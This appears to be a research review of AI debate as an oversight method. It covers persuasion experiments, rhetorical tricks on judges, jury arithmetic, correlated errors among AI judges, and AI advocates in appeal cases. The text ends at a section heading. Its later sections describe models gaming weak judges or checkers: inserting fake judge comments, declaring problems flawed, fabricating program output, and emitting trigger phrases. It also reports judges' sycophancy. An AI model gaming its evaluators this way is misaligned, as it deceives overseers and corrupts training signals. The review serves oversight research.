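The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from volume, much as it does for tournament debaters who use "spreading". The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the AI systems did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut their checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12.

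The total number of claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of those claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly people felt that the persuader had lied or made things up.

AI debates can impose the same word limit, and experiments often have. Carro and colleagues, for example, allowed 100 words per turn. For the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, a cap like this may remove most of the advantage over a human advocate. It wouldn't help against a future model that chose its few words much better than people do.

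Some researchers doubt that laboratory results like these matter much outside the laboratory. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, places AI's overall persuasiveness somewhere between that of an average person and an average professional, because its real-world effects seem much smaller than the experiments suggest. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that success in studies has not carried over to real campaigns. The laboratory results also conflict. In an experiment by Cheung (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants found AI advisers more convincing than human ones, but neither changed participants' donation decisions. In contrast, Hackenburg and colleagues' AI system, which was instructed to raise money, raised over three times as much as professional canvassers, measured against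 the neutral conversation.

These doubts are stronger for elections than for AI debate. A voter can ignore a chatbot, and the effects fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A debate judge has to read the whole exchange and gives a verdict immediately, so a laboratory experiment is a fairly good model of debate judging.

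However, the persuaders in these experiments had no opponent, which matters because people may not argue back themselves. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which an AI system wrote all the messages, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was AI argued less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in persuading a machine. A judge with this habit would be vulnerable in consultancy, but in a debate the second debater does the arguing.

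Debaters might also tailor their arguments to a particular judge. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a study of 900 people by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given personal information about its listeners, had 81% higher odds of persuading them than human persuaders without that information. Lawyers do some of this when they question potential jurors. AI developers can withhold such information from the debaters, as Carro and colleagues did with their judges' existing beliefs.

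### Rhetoric in the detective-story debates

Liu and colleagues tested whether rhetorical tricks still work when there is an opponent. For each of four detective stories with known culprits, they generated one plain debate and 16 versions in which one side used a trick. The tricks included introducing key facts early to anchor the judge, committing a logical fallacy, using jargon and speaking at greater length. The side using the trick was sometimes the one accusing the real culprit and sometimes its opponent. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose the suspect they thought was guilty, with a 50-cent bonus for a correct answer.

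The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If a judge were otherwise equally likely to choose either suspect, the side using a trick would win about 59% of the time. The estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which may account for part of their effect.

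The researchers had screened the manipulated debates with six AI models and kept only those in which the trick moved at least one model in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction. The 8.6-point figure therefore comes from tricks that had already worked on at least one model. That selection suits a study of vulnerability, but the figure may overstate the effect of an ordinary rhetorical flourish.

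A bigger limitation is that the opponent never answered the trick. To change as little as possible between versions, Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulating side's speeches, so the opponent was still replying to the plain version. The experiment therefore measured how well a trick works on a judge who has heard a competing case, but not whether an opponent can defeat the trick by pointing it out.

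The judges also did badly overall. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The difference may just mean that two of the mysteries were easier, because Liu and colleagues kept the speaking order fixed within each story, with the truthful side first in two stories and second in the other two. It therefore doesn't establish that speaking first was an advantage. The AI judge in Carro and colleagues' 2025 experiment usually favoured the second speaker.

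### Judges who start with the wrong idea

A judge's own beliefs can distort a verdict as much as a debater's rhetoric can. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could cite scientific sources. Judges could ask questions, and gave an answer before and after each session.

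| Accuracy before → after | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All judges | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. Among sceptical judges, its lead over consultancy was small enough to be chance.

Having an opponent made a large difference for mainstream judges who started with the right answer. When GPT-4o acted as a consultant and argued unopposed for the wrong answer, only 39.5% of these judges kept the right one. In debate, where one copy of GPT-4o always argues for the wrong answer and another copy opposes it, about 87% did.

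Debate also left judges less overconfident than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancy.

Carro and colleagues used a stronger debater and collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. Their judges became more accurate after debate but only more confident after consultancy. The improvement in accuracy is statistically significant, but the debate group started ten points below the consultancy group, and the final figures (57.6% and 48.8%) differ by only about nine points. With groups of this size, that difference could easily be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues' 896 sessions are firmer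 evidence that debate beats consultancy, though they used an older model.

Developers could also use judges' confidence. Across two of Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges answered correctly 61.3% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time when they were at least 75% confident. Developers could train only on confident verdicts, but debaters would then gain from making judges confident as well as from convincing them.

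### Can the opponent expose the trick?

The usual reply to Tyre is that the judge has help against a superhuman persuader, because an equally capable opponent recognises the manipulation and has a strong incentive to explain it. This extends the central claim of AI debate from refuting lies to exposing rhetorical tricks.

Whether a debater can defeat an opponent's trick by explaining it to the judge depends on the trick. Some tricks lose their force once explained, as when a judge learns that an impressive technical term means nothing. Others are more like optical illusions. Two lines can still look unequal after you have measured them, although most people will then trust the ruler. A debater can defeat this kind of trick if the judge has a similar check to trust. If the trick also makes the judge distrust the debater who explains it, the explanation may not help.

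Liu and colleagues' results weakly support the reply. The 88 judges who correctly identified the side that had used a trick voted for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. But the researchers asked about tricks only after the verdict, and judges who had already rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. Only 30% of judges identified the side, so most would have needed the opponent's help to do so.

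*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* tests the reply more directly, in a much simpler experiment with images. It varied how hard AI agents searched for the most persuasive evidence to show a judge program. When the judge didn't learn, consultancy became less accurate as the agents grew more capable, while debate stayed about as accurate, so an opponent seemed to protect the judge. However, debate barely beat showing the judge random parts of the image several times and combining the answers, and once the judges were trained too, debate was about as good as consultancy.

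In Khan and colleagues' hidden-story experiments, more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. Tyre's argument doesn't rule this out, because what is persuasive may differ little from what is true when judges have verified quotations. The experiments also don't show what would happen with debaters far more capable than the models of 2024.

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher, has questioned whether so large a gap is the right case to plan for. In an online exchange, a critic imagined an inventor who claims that a box produces electricity forever, and a judge who can't follow the physics that rules it out. Shah replied that the judge doesn't have to understand the whole argument. The debaters can split it into smaller claims, such as whether people have tested the conservation of energy many times, and the judge rules only on the one they dispute. Shah doesn't expect debaters to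 use concepts that judges couldn't grasp even with unlimited time and explanation. He would keep the gap small by having systems that developers already trust help supervise slightly stronger ones.

The critic answered that people already fail to understand each other across much smaller gaps. Shah replied that ordinary arguments are short and aim at mutual understanding, which debate doesn't require. That is a fair distinction, but assuming "unlimited time" ignores the limits of human attention. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists limited attention and biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision, and Carro and colleagues kept each debate to about 600 words to hold people's attention.

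Keeping the capability gap between judges and debaters small would probably mean using AI judges, or people with AI help, and the evidence on AI judges is uneven. Rahman and colleagues' AI judges were right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about the same as people, and 78.5% when the researchers gave them human-like profiles. Carro and colleagues tested five commercial models without telling them what to believe, and only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be chance. When the researchers gave it a mistaken view of the topic, its accuracy was 13.1% before the debate and 8.1% after. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% when half of its judgments started from mistaken views.

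Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate helps most when the judge is moderately less capable than the debaters. Small open models were perhaps too weak to benefit as judges, and Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5. But the human judges, who were presumably the furthest behind, did benefit, so the size of the gap can't be the whole explanation.

When AI judges make mistakes, they are often too trusting. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, accepting a wrong answer accounted for at least 70% of errors in 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats. The stronger judges avoided this pattern only when they had no transcript and had to work out the answer themselves.

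### Letting a debater overrule people's mistakes

In 2025, Irving proposed a way to make debate tolerate systematic human error. Alice defends a claim, Bob tries to refute it, and some disputed steps end with a question to a person. Irving assumes that people answer no more than a small fraction of questions wrongly, but that nobody knows which. Bob may then choose a set of questions on which he can replace people's answers with anything he likes. If R(x) = 1 means that Bob has chosen question x, the rule is

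Pr[R(x) = 1] ≤ ε,

where ε is the assumed error rate and x is a question drawn at random from some standard collection.

An honest Bob uses this power to correct the mistakes a false argument depends on, but a dishonest Bob can spoil correct answers, so Alice needs an argument that can survive some sabotage. Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and Bob can replace the answers to a fraction ε of them. If ε is 1%, he can replace 100 answers. If Alice's case depends on one expert's opinion, Bob replaces it and wins. If it depends on a majority of 1,000 opinions, 700 of them in her favour, he can only reduce her support to 600, and she still wins.

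Bob's set would usually be too large to write down, so Irving uses a saved copy of Bob, as in cross-examination. Anyone can ask the copy whether it would replace the answer to a particular question. Asking it about a random sample of questions shows whether Bob is staying within his limit.

Irving points out that it matters which set of questions the 1% refers to. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, while skilled debaters steer them towards strange ones that fall almost entirely in the other 1%. Developers could measure errors on the questions that trained debaters raise, but they want debate for questions whose answers they don't know. Irving suggests that larger teams of experts with more time could check some of them. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it a little. This would show how much error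 they could guard against while keeping the system useful, but not how much error there was.

Under this rule, true claims about narrow subjects can also lose. If the dispute is about one rare chemical, every question about that chemical may fit within Bob's 1%, and he can replace all the answers. One reader made a similar objection, using computer programs as the example. This failure is relatively safe, because Alice loses a true claim instead of winning a false one. But if people are wrong more often than ε allows, false claims can also win.

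### Debate before a jury

Voudouris's partial remedy is to put the debate before several human judges instead of one. *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, by Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, describes the mathematics behind this, Condorcet's jury theorem. If jurors err independently and each is right more than half the time, adding jurors makes the majority more accurate.

For three jurors who are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

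p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

If each juror independently has a 70% chance of being right, the majority of a three-person jury is right 78% of the time, and the majority of an 11-person jury 92%. But if a bias that all the jurors share lowers each one's chance to 40% on some question, adding jurors makes the majority less accurate, from 35% with three jurors to 25% with 11.

So a jury's value depends on how often the debaters can steer it onto a shared bias. If they manage this in a fraction s of debates, a single juror is right with probability 0.7 − 0.3s and a jury of three with probability 0.784 − 0.432s. The jury is more accurate until s reaches about 64%. On ordinary questions s is well below that, but debaters that had learned a judge's weaknesses in training might raise it that far.

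A jury can also fail for reasons other than shared bias. If the jurors are copies of one AI model and always make the same mistakes, three of them together are right exactly as often as one.

When Carro and colleagues combined human judges' votes by majority, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure they found for people. Both final figures are slightly lower than Condorcet's arithmetic would predict, since three independent judges, each right 61.3% of the time, would produce a correct majority about 67% of the time.

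Discussion did not make the human judges more accurate. In the groups that discussed the debate after reading it, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

Requiring panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges in the minority gave in. Under this requirement, minority judges changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for majority judges. Without it, minority judges who were right still changed their answer more often (25.8%) than those who were wrong (17.7%), even though the judges who were right had been more confident. Federal criminal juries must be unanimous, so a developer who copied the courtroom closely would also copy the rule that did the most harm in this experiment.

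Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on mixed panels, which had seven judges drawn from five different models, while accuracy on panels of seven copies of the same model went from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also had varied demographic profiles, so it isn't clear whether the different models or the different profiles helped. Increasing the number of judges from three to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy in any format.

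Choosing human judges with varied backgrounds may reduce political or professional biases, but nearly everyone probably makes some errors, such as anchoring. Adding AI jurors might help if they make different mistakes from people. When Carro and colleagues had people discuss a debate with two AI models, the people's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

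## AI advocates before AI judges in real appeal cases

An AI model can decide the same appeal hundreds of times without remembering earlier hearings. Researchers can therefore measure how often a different advocate would have changed the result, which no court can do. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had AI models argue both sides of real appeals, with other AI models as judges. They published the main results in April 2026 and later added further tests.

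### Fifteen split decisions

Suttle and Lillis chose 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, which they took as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree about the answer. Five came from the US federal appeals courts, five from the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and five from the Supreme Court of Ireland.

Four models, chosen to differ in skill, acted as advocates: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote several arguments of up to 300 words for each side. The 20 judges ranged from GPT-5.1 to small open models, and most of these models were used twice, once with more reasoning and once with less. In each trial, every judge read the same facts and the same two arguments by different advocates, then named a winner. The experiment produced about 24,000 verdicts.

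Chance decided which side each advocate argued, so over many trials neither should have had the better cases. If two advocates met n times and won m₁ and m₂ times, the judge's persuadability for that pair was

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n.

A judge who ignored the arguments would score close to 0. The score would be 0.25 if one advocate won 75 times out of 100, and 0.5 if one advocate always won. Running every case twice, with the advocates swapping sides, would have been a cleaner test, because random assignment can give one advocate more of the strong sides by chance.

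Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The measure counts a lead for either advocate, so with this many trials, a judge who ignored the arguments would score about 54%, only slightly below the lower figure.

In the most lopsided pairings, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and 91% of the time, depending on the judge. Its win rate exceeded 90% only when DeepSeek-chat, an open model, was the judge. The rate was about 74% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning judged, and about 67% when Gemini 3 Pro did.

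### Judges who can't tell the arguments apart

The judge at 63% was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with minimal reasoning. Two further tests suggest that it was not the most independent of the 20 judges, although the 63% figure could be read that way.

Suttle and Lillis asked each judge to decide cases without any arguments, then showed it only GPT-5.1's argument for the party it had ruled against. GPT-5-nano changed its verdict 82% of the time. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (which had replaced Gemini 3 Pro by then) changed theirs between 7% and 19% of the time. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the two sides, GPT-5-nano changed 58% of its verdicts, compared with the roughly 50% expected from tossing a coin. So its low persuadability seems to come from being unable to tell which argument was better.

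Argument order affected the strongest judges much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 11% of its verdicts when the order changed. Some of these changes were probably noise, because at its lower reasoning setting it gave its usual answer only 89% of the time when it decided the same case repeatedly without arguments. Order can do more harm on questions with a right answer. Carro and colleagues found that when Gemma judges began with an accurate view of the topic, their accuracy rose from 77% to 95% with the arguments in one order and fell to 29% in the other.

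The one-sided test also shows the value of an opponent. Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, changed its verdict 93% of the time with reasoning switched on, so a consultant could have talked it into almost any verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed only 11% of its verdicts when it read the opposing argument afresh, but 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its own earlier answer. Suttle and Lillis attribute this difference to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, and point out that two opposing advocates leave the model with no single user to agree with.

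### Persuaded is not the same as wrong

Nobody knows the right answers to these appeals, so the experiment can't show that persuasion made the judges worse. The law in each case was unclear enough for senior judges to disagree, and a hearing would be pointless if argument could never change the outcome. Suttle and Lillis say a judge should be open to persuasion without simply siding with the better advocate, but they don't claim to know what score would show the right balance.

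More important for AI debate, the AI judges apparently reacted to something in GPT-4o's arguments that people with legal training didn't consider a weakness. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments, each pair written for the same side of the same case, and picked the one more likely to persuade a court. They agreed with each other on only 100 pairs. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges did. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive, but neither graduate rated it lowest.

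The judges also differed in how often they sided with the advocate who made more separate points. That advocate won 59% of the time before the small model Qwen3-8B with reasoning, but only about 44% of the time before Gemini 3 Pro. These correlations may not reflect the judges' preferences, since an advocate with a strong case may need fewer points. But if such a preference is real, debaters could learn it through training and use it for judge hacking.

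AI judges were harder to persuade in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), which used questions without agreed answers, including moral ones. They kept to their initial views whichever models debated. The judges in the appeal cases may have changed their views more because the advocates could raise points of law the judges hadn't considered.

The appeals are limited evidence about AI debate for two reasons. The advocates never replied to each other, so neither side could expose the other's bad arguments. And no human judges decided the same cases from the same arguments, so we don't know whether the AI judges are more or less persuadable than people. Suttle and Lillis say the right comparison would be with senior lawyers and judges.

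### Problems with answers that a computer can check

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal avoided the problem of unknown answers by using 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. The proposer and critic were copies of the same model, and the judge was a weaker model from the same developer. Adding a critic helped the judge in three of five pairings. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its solution without a critic.

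| Debaters and judge | Task | Solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked for itself (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
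| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points (could be chance) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67% → 53% |

The gains are measured on a score that weights right and wrong solutions equally. The last column shows how often the judge worked through the problem itself, based on a review of transcripts in which it reached the correct verdict. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pairing fell to 7.3 points.

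Debate helped when the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the unaided judge did, and the judge checked the critic's objection instead of relying on it as testimony. Neither condition held in the last two pairings, where the judge did less checking once it had a critic to rely on. Because both were missing together, the experiment can't show which mattered more, and five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

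The successful judges were also highly persuadable. Their scores ended up within three points of the critic's, so they gained nearly all of its advantage. They were right to follow the critic because it knew more and had no reason to mislead them. A judge that followed a dishonest critic as closely would do badly unless its own checks caught the lies.

The extra compute used by a second model doesn't seem to explain the gains from debate. In the two code pairings where Elasky and colleagues tested this, consultancy with a second consultant still did worse than debate.

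Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the three successful pairings, 94–99% of verdicts were the same whether the judge saw the full debate or only the proposed solution and the critic's opening statement. This is surprising because each reply in the 2018 holiday example could reverse the answer. One reason may be that the critic mostly erred by accepting wrong solutions and rarely invented objections to right ones, so the proposer had few false accusations to answer. A judge that can check an objection itself also has little need for a reply. Rebuttals might matter more with a critic that had learned to win by making false objections, but Elasky and colleagues didn't train their debaters.

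### Keeping the advocates' arguments from the judge

Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, made their judge check the evidence by giving it no other basis for a decision. Two models proposed quotations for or against a factual claim, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. An "auditor" model then read each quotation without knowing which model had proposed it or what it was supposed to prove. A fixed rule derived a verdict from the auditor's readings, or gave no verdict if the auditor accepted none of the quotations.

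With this design, which model played the advocates made little difference. The experiment used two Qwen models, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. Swapping the models that proposed quotations changed whether the system was right on 8–10% of the claims, about as many as when a single judge read the passages in a different order. Swapping the model used as the auditor changed whether the system was right on 19–20% of the claims.

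This resistance made the system indecisive, and it reached no verdict on almost half of the 300 claims. With the smaller model in every role, it was right on 164 claims, while the same model was right on 186 when it read the evidence and decided alone. Advocates who can't explain their evidence are less able to mislead a judge, but they also can't help a judge who doesn't see why a quotation matters.

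### When judge and debaters make the same mistakes

An AI judge may understand an AI debater as readily as jurors understand lawyers, especially if the same developer built both. It may also follow arguments that a person would find hard. But similar systems can overlook the same errors.

Suppose a proposer gives 20 wrong answers and the critic misses 30% of them, or six. If the judge also misses 30%, and its errors are independent of the critic's, about two wrong answers get past both. All six get through if the judge misses the same ones as the critic.

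*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. Models from the same company and more accurate models shared wrong answers more often.

Kim and colleagues also used some models' answers to grade others. A judge that grades this way overrates weaker models because it accepts any wrong answer it would have given itself. It also rejects right answers to questions it would have got wrong, so it underrates stronger models. AI debate most needs to fix this second error, because the debaters are supposed to know more than the judge.

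An AI judge may favour a model similar to itself even when the two aren't copies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that all nine of its AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, after allowing for the models' accuracy. The study used models from 2024 but also found that mistakes became more alike as models improved.

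Later measurements fit that trend. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three models from different companies, to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means they always erred together. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, but the small models were right only about two thirds of the time. A weaker judge may therefore share fewer of a strong debater's errors, but it makes many more of its own.

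Correlation also reduces the value of a jury. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence followed from another. This makes the nine votes worth about 2.2. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Kohli's figures for human annotators on the same three datasets were between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, so people's errors overlap too, but apparently less.

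These experiments tested models that answered or judged alone, whereas in a debate, a debater's objection might correct an error that the debater and the judge shared at first. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a critic against a proposer in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, where 37 models checked one another's solutions. Checking helped most when the two models came from different families, and least when a model checked its own work. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong solutions from their own family.

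Pavlíček and colleagues describe one such case. They gave the system the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, along with passages written for other claims. One passage mentioned a prank website called React 365, which had nothing to do with veganism. Both copies of the smaller Qwen model quoted it as evidence against the claim, and a third copy, acting as auditor, agreed. When the larger Qwen model was the auditor instead, it found that the passage neither supported nor contradicted the claim.

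Choosing a judge from another developer won't necessarily solve the problem. Pavlíček and colleagues measured how much models' errors overlap, on a scale from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (errors on exactly the same claims). The overlap was 0.78 between the larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma 4, but only 0.52 between the two Qwen models. Developers would have to measure the overlap on their own questions, which they can do only where they know the answers.

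These findings suggest that Elasky and colleagues may have underestimated what a critic can do, because their proposer and critic were copies of the same model and the judge came from the same developer. Even so, the critics caught many errors. The debater models solved 60–74% of the problems but classified 76–91% of solutions correctly, so a copy can find the original's mistakes, at least where checking a solution is easier than producing one.

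Favouritism could also have affected the appeal cases, since GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as both advocates and judges. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), an experiment with medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, and hiding the models' names barely helped. But *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports no preference for a judge's own family after adjusting for answer quality. Suttle and Lillis don't report a test for favouritism, but judges from other developers also found GPT-4o the weakest advocate, so favouritism can't fully explain that result.

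### Identical advocates

Suttle and Lillis chose unequal advocates on purpose. Self-play, in which a model argues against itself, would remove most of that inequality. They also ran a smaller self-play test in which one copy had a summary of the real lawyers' arguments and the other had only the facts and the legal question.

| Judge | GPT-4o with the lawyers' arguments against GPT-4o without | GPT-5.1 with the lawyers' arguments against GPT-5.1 without |
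|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 68% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59% | 54% |

The better-informed copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but only the 68% figure is statistically significant on its own. This advantage is much smaller than a stronger model's advantage over a weaker one. With DeepSeek-chat as judge, for example, the stronger advocate in the most lopsided pairing won about 90% of the time. Using identical debaters would therefore remove most of the effect that Suttle and Lillis measured, though developers would still need to give both copies the same information. The weaker model gained more from the lawyers' arguments, which suggests that the judges' decisions depended at least partly on legal content, not just style.

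With equal advocates, the result depends more on the case and on the judge's own leanings. Even with unequal advocates, each judge clearly favoured one party in six to 14 of the 15 appeals. This may be acceptable in court, because society appoints judges to use their own judgement when the law is unclear. But if an AI judge leans towards a false answer to a factual question, the honest debater has to overcome that lean even against an equal opponent.

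## When the verdict trains the debater: Google DeepMind's 2026 experiment

A court's verdict settles one case. If the trial judge is biased towards one side, the other side suffers once and may appeal, and the lawyers go on to their next cases largely unchanged. In AI debate, the verdict is also a reward that training uses to change the debater. The changed debater then argues the next round, so a bias that the judge repeats thousands of times shapes what the debater says.

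In their 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues were interested only in Alice's first answer, which is all they would keep once the model was in use. The model may never debate again after training. A single wrong verdict therefore matters little, because training depends on which kinds of answer the verdicts reward on average. A judge who is better at deciding cases can be worse at rewarding the right kinds of answer.

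### Two judges

Suppose judge A gets 10% of verdicts wrong, at random. Judge B gets 2% wrong, always because it accepts any answer that cites a famous theorem, whether or not the theorem applies. The model being judged is right half the time, and 4% of its answers cite a famous theorem. Half of those are wrong and B accepts them, which accounts for the 2%. B is the better choice for someone with a single dispute to settle.

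Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. If an accepted answer earns 1 and a rejected one earns 0, the average rewards are as follows.

| Answer | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right, no theorem cited | 0.9 | 1 |
| Wrong, no theorem cited | 0.1 | 0 |
| Right, theorem cited | 0.9 | 1 |
| Wrong, theorem cited | 0.1 | 1 |

With A, the model can raise its reward only by getting more answers right, because citing a theorem makes no difference. With B, it can earn a reward of 1 every time by always citing a theorem. If each round of training raised the odds of a citation by 10%, citations would go from 4% of answers to 99% in about 82 rounds. If the model were still right only half the time, B would then be wrong about nearly half of the model's answers, up from 2% before training.

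Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran experiments much like this. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using a deliberately faulty automatic checker. Random faults mostly just delayed learning. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to open with that word. It still did most sums properly, but it stopped improving too early because every answer now earned full marks.

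When the word was "python", the model learned to write a program and make up the program's output. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that the model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after training with a faultless checker. Egashira and colleagues warn that accuracy can collapse this way even when the checker makes very few errors at the start.

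Random errors have a cost too. If a judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share r of right ones, being right raises the average reward by

J = 1 − f − r.

For A, J is 0.8. In theory, learning slows as J shrinks, stops when J reaches 0 and goes backwards below that. Gupta and Joshi show that actual models vary a good deal. One Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training in which 40% of the questions had their rewards reversed, only about four points less than with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed at 30%. In another experiment, reversing 10% of individual rewards, which is A's error rate, lowered scores by three to five points, so even A, which is safer than B, does some harm.

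Real AI judges can have weaknesses like B's. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept answers with a generic opening. After training against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were the words "Thought Process:".

### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, using a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a judge that stayed the same throughout. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that and soon passed it, as a future model might surpass the older one that supervises it.

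In the version without a critic, Alice wrote a solution and the judge accepted or rejected it. In the debate version, Bob, the same model in another role, wrote a short critique before the judge decided. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained a model on the true answers, which they otherwise used only to measure progress.

Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert fake comments from the judge or Bob. At 30% of the way through training, she did this about 90% of the time, and by 60% she almost always did. She also adopted an authoritative tone and declared problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

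Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is correct and 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right. Simple accuracy could have hidden the problem, because if Alice is right 75% of the time, a judge who accepts all her answers is too. The coefficient fell steadily without Bob and stayed stable for much longer with him.

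With Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without him and 77.3% with true answers, so the critic closed

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap.

Two points is a small gain. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they say this is overconfident because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy didn't fall after the peak. Developers who train on questions without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they wouldn't know when to stop. Some of this stability may come from slower training, however. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter when they added Bob, and only about half of each batch trained Alice.

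They also found that tricks carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. Their explanation is that different problems need different mathematics, while the judge may have the same weaknesses on all of them. In the two-judge example, the model has to work out each right answer separately, but citing a theorem works every time.

### What the critic learned

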